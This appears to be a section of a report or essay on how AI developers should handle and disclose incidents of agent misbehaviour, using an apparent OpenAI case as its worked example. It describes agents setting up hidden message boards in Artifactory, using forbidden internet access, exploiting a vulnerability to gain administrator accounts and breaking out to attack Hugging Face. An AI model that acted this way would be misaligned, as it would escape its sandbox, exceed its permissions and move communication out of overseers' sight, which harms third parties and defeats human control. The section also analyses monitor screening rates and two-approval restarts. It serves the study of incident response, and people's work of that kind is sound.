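One person should be able to stop a run, but restarting it should require two approvals. A mistaken restart can repeat the incident, which is worse than the wasted computing time and irritated researchers that result from an unnecessary pause. A security engineer would confirm that the route the agents used is closed. An alignment researcher would confirm either that somebody understands why the agents used it or that the new restrictions will hold even if nobody does.

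### Telling other people

People whose passwords or data an agent has taken need to be told quickly, even if the company is still investigating. A public description of a model's behaviour can come later, but it should come before the company has finished retraining the model.

A fixed deadline would help, but its length matters. The software industry often allows 90 days. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who privately told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from ChatGPT and published after 90 days. If OpenAI had applied that deadline to the message board, counting from the first sighting on about 26 May, it would have had until 24 August, two days before it published its technical report. For the German wiki, counting from the visits of 21 June, the deadline would have been 19 September, two weeks after outside researchers had made it public.

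Under CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline, publication would have been due on 10 July and 5 August. Publication on 10 July probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which was about to begin. But to meet that deadline, somebody would have had to write an account of the message board, and would presumably have asked whether agents were still using it. The deadline has to run from the first sighting, because if it ran from the diagnosis, a company could delay publication by not making one.

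Reporters also need a way to challenge a vendor's rejection. In coordinated flaw disclosure, they can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data. A vendor could show the panel, for instance, that the researcher's 300 evaluation-like tasks were easier than the ordinary ones, without publishing its logs. Organisers tested such a panel at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, and Longpre and colleagues see the trial as evidence that the approach is feasible on a large scale.

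*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a neutral body that would give each confirmed safety hazard a number, much as CVE does for vulnerabilities. Firms that build products on the same model could then tell whether they were seeing the same problem.

### The cost of sorting 5,000 reports

A single intake will receive a great deal of rubbish. Suppose a developer gets 5,000 reports a month and 20 of them matter for alignment. An automatic screen catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 4,980. It passes on

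20 × 0.90 = 18 real cases

4,980 × 0.05 = 249 false ones

so only 18 of the 267 flagged reports, or about 1 in 15, are real. The screen isn't especially bad. Real cases are so rare that even a small error rate among the rest swamps them.

If a specialist spends two hours on each flagged report, the 267 reports take 534 hours. Each specialist has about 130 hours a month for casework, so the work requires roughly four people, who would spend 93% of their time on false alarms. Alignment researchers are expensive and would soon leave, so a company would do better to train triage staff and call in researchers for the reports that the staff can't rule out.

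A second screen helps a lot. Suppose an AI agent fetches the logs for each flagged report, reruns the task and keeps 90% of the real cases but only 10% of the false ones. That leaves about 16 real cases and 25 false ones, so about two in five are real. Those 41 reports would take about 82 hours, which one person could manage. Wang and colleagues paid an average of $3.28 to build a replication. At that price, building one for each of the 267 reports would cost about $900 a month, plus the cost of running them.

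But the process now misses four of the 20 real cases instead of two. Improving the first screen would avoid the two extra misses. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary reports instead of 5%, it would pass on 18 real cases and 50 false ones, so about one in four flagged reports would be real. For half the flagged reports to be real, the screen would have to wrongly flag only about 0.36% of the ordinary reports.

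Developers can easily overestimate how good a screen is. If they test this one on equal numbers of real and ordinary reports, about 95% of what it flags will be real, compared with 7% in the actual queue. Sheahan tested OpenAI's judges on a collection built to contain more misbehaviour than normal traffic. This is a sensible way to compare judges, but a larger share of what they flag would be false alarms in ordinary use.

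OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of screening for the company's own agents: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and then a human response. Checks that need few resources can cover everything, while the more intensive ones deal with what is left. Even so, The Next Web puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at 20%. That figure is for watching agents at work, which involves far more material than 5,000 written reports.

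OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents raised about 200 moderate alerts a month. If each took two hours to review, they would occupy about three people. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others they hadn't reported. This comparison is encouraging, but it can't reveal failures that both missed.

To find out what a screen misses, staff could add old, confirmed cases to the queue and count how many pass the screen. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents in a similar way. Reading a random sample of rejected reports would be less informative. In the example, only two of the 4,733 rejected reports are real, so a sample of 100 has about a 4% chance of including either one.

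Grouping similar reports before screening also helps. If three people report the same flaw and the screen has a 10% chance of missing each report, it will miss all three only once in 1,000 times, provided the misses are independent. They may not be, because the screen could reject every report of an unfamiliar kind of deception. Any report of an event on the list of compulsory calls should therefore go straight to a person.

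### The July outage under this process

A better form for outsiders would have made no difference to the July outage, because nobody outside OpenAI could see the message board in Artifactory. A joint process would have had its first and best chance of changing the outcome in late May, when an internal team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access. The agents hadn't yet gained administrator access to Artifactory. The rule would have required the team to call both security and alignment staff about either sighting. If the team had known the rule and followed it, those staff would have had more than six weeks to act before the break-in at Hugging Face.

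Next, on 27 June, security responders found the board but let the test continue. A compulsory call would have brought in someone who studies models. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, agents had obtained administrator access on the evening of 26 June and created two accounts for themselves. A closer look might also have revealed this, but OpenAI found signs of it only on 5 July, after the service had collapsed.

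By 5 July the label should have been "more than one", because the company's own models had exploited a software vulnerability. An alignment researcher could have read the agents' messages in the preserved storage while security staff repaired Artifactory. The tests would have stayed off until both had approved a restart. Instead, the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

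Requiring that second approval might have prevented the attack, but the security engineer would have had good reasons to give it. The known vulnerability was closed, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The agents later got out through a different weakness that nobody knew about.

The alignment researcher would have had better grounds for refusing. While the first board and the unintended internet access were available, OpenAI was training the agents that would set up the second board. Clearing the first board couldn't remove whatever they had learned from it. But a researcher with a day or two to decide might not have discovered this, and might have seen the notes as a curious habit that the repair had ended.

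OpenAI concedes in its technical report that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but writes "should have" in a shorter account published the same day. The stronger wording seems right for late May and 27 June, when people had already seen the behaviour and needed only a rule requiring them to report it.

Stopping ExploitGym alone might not have been enough at any of these points, because the first notes in Artifactory came from agents in ordinary training. An order to stop would have had to cover the models as well as the test. OpenAI eventually did this on 25 July, when it halted all training and use of the main model and every model derived from it.
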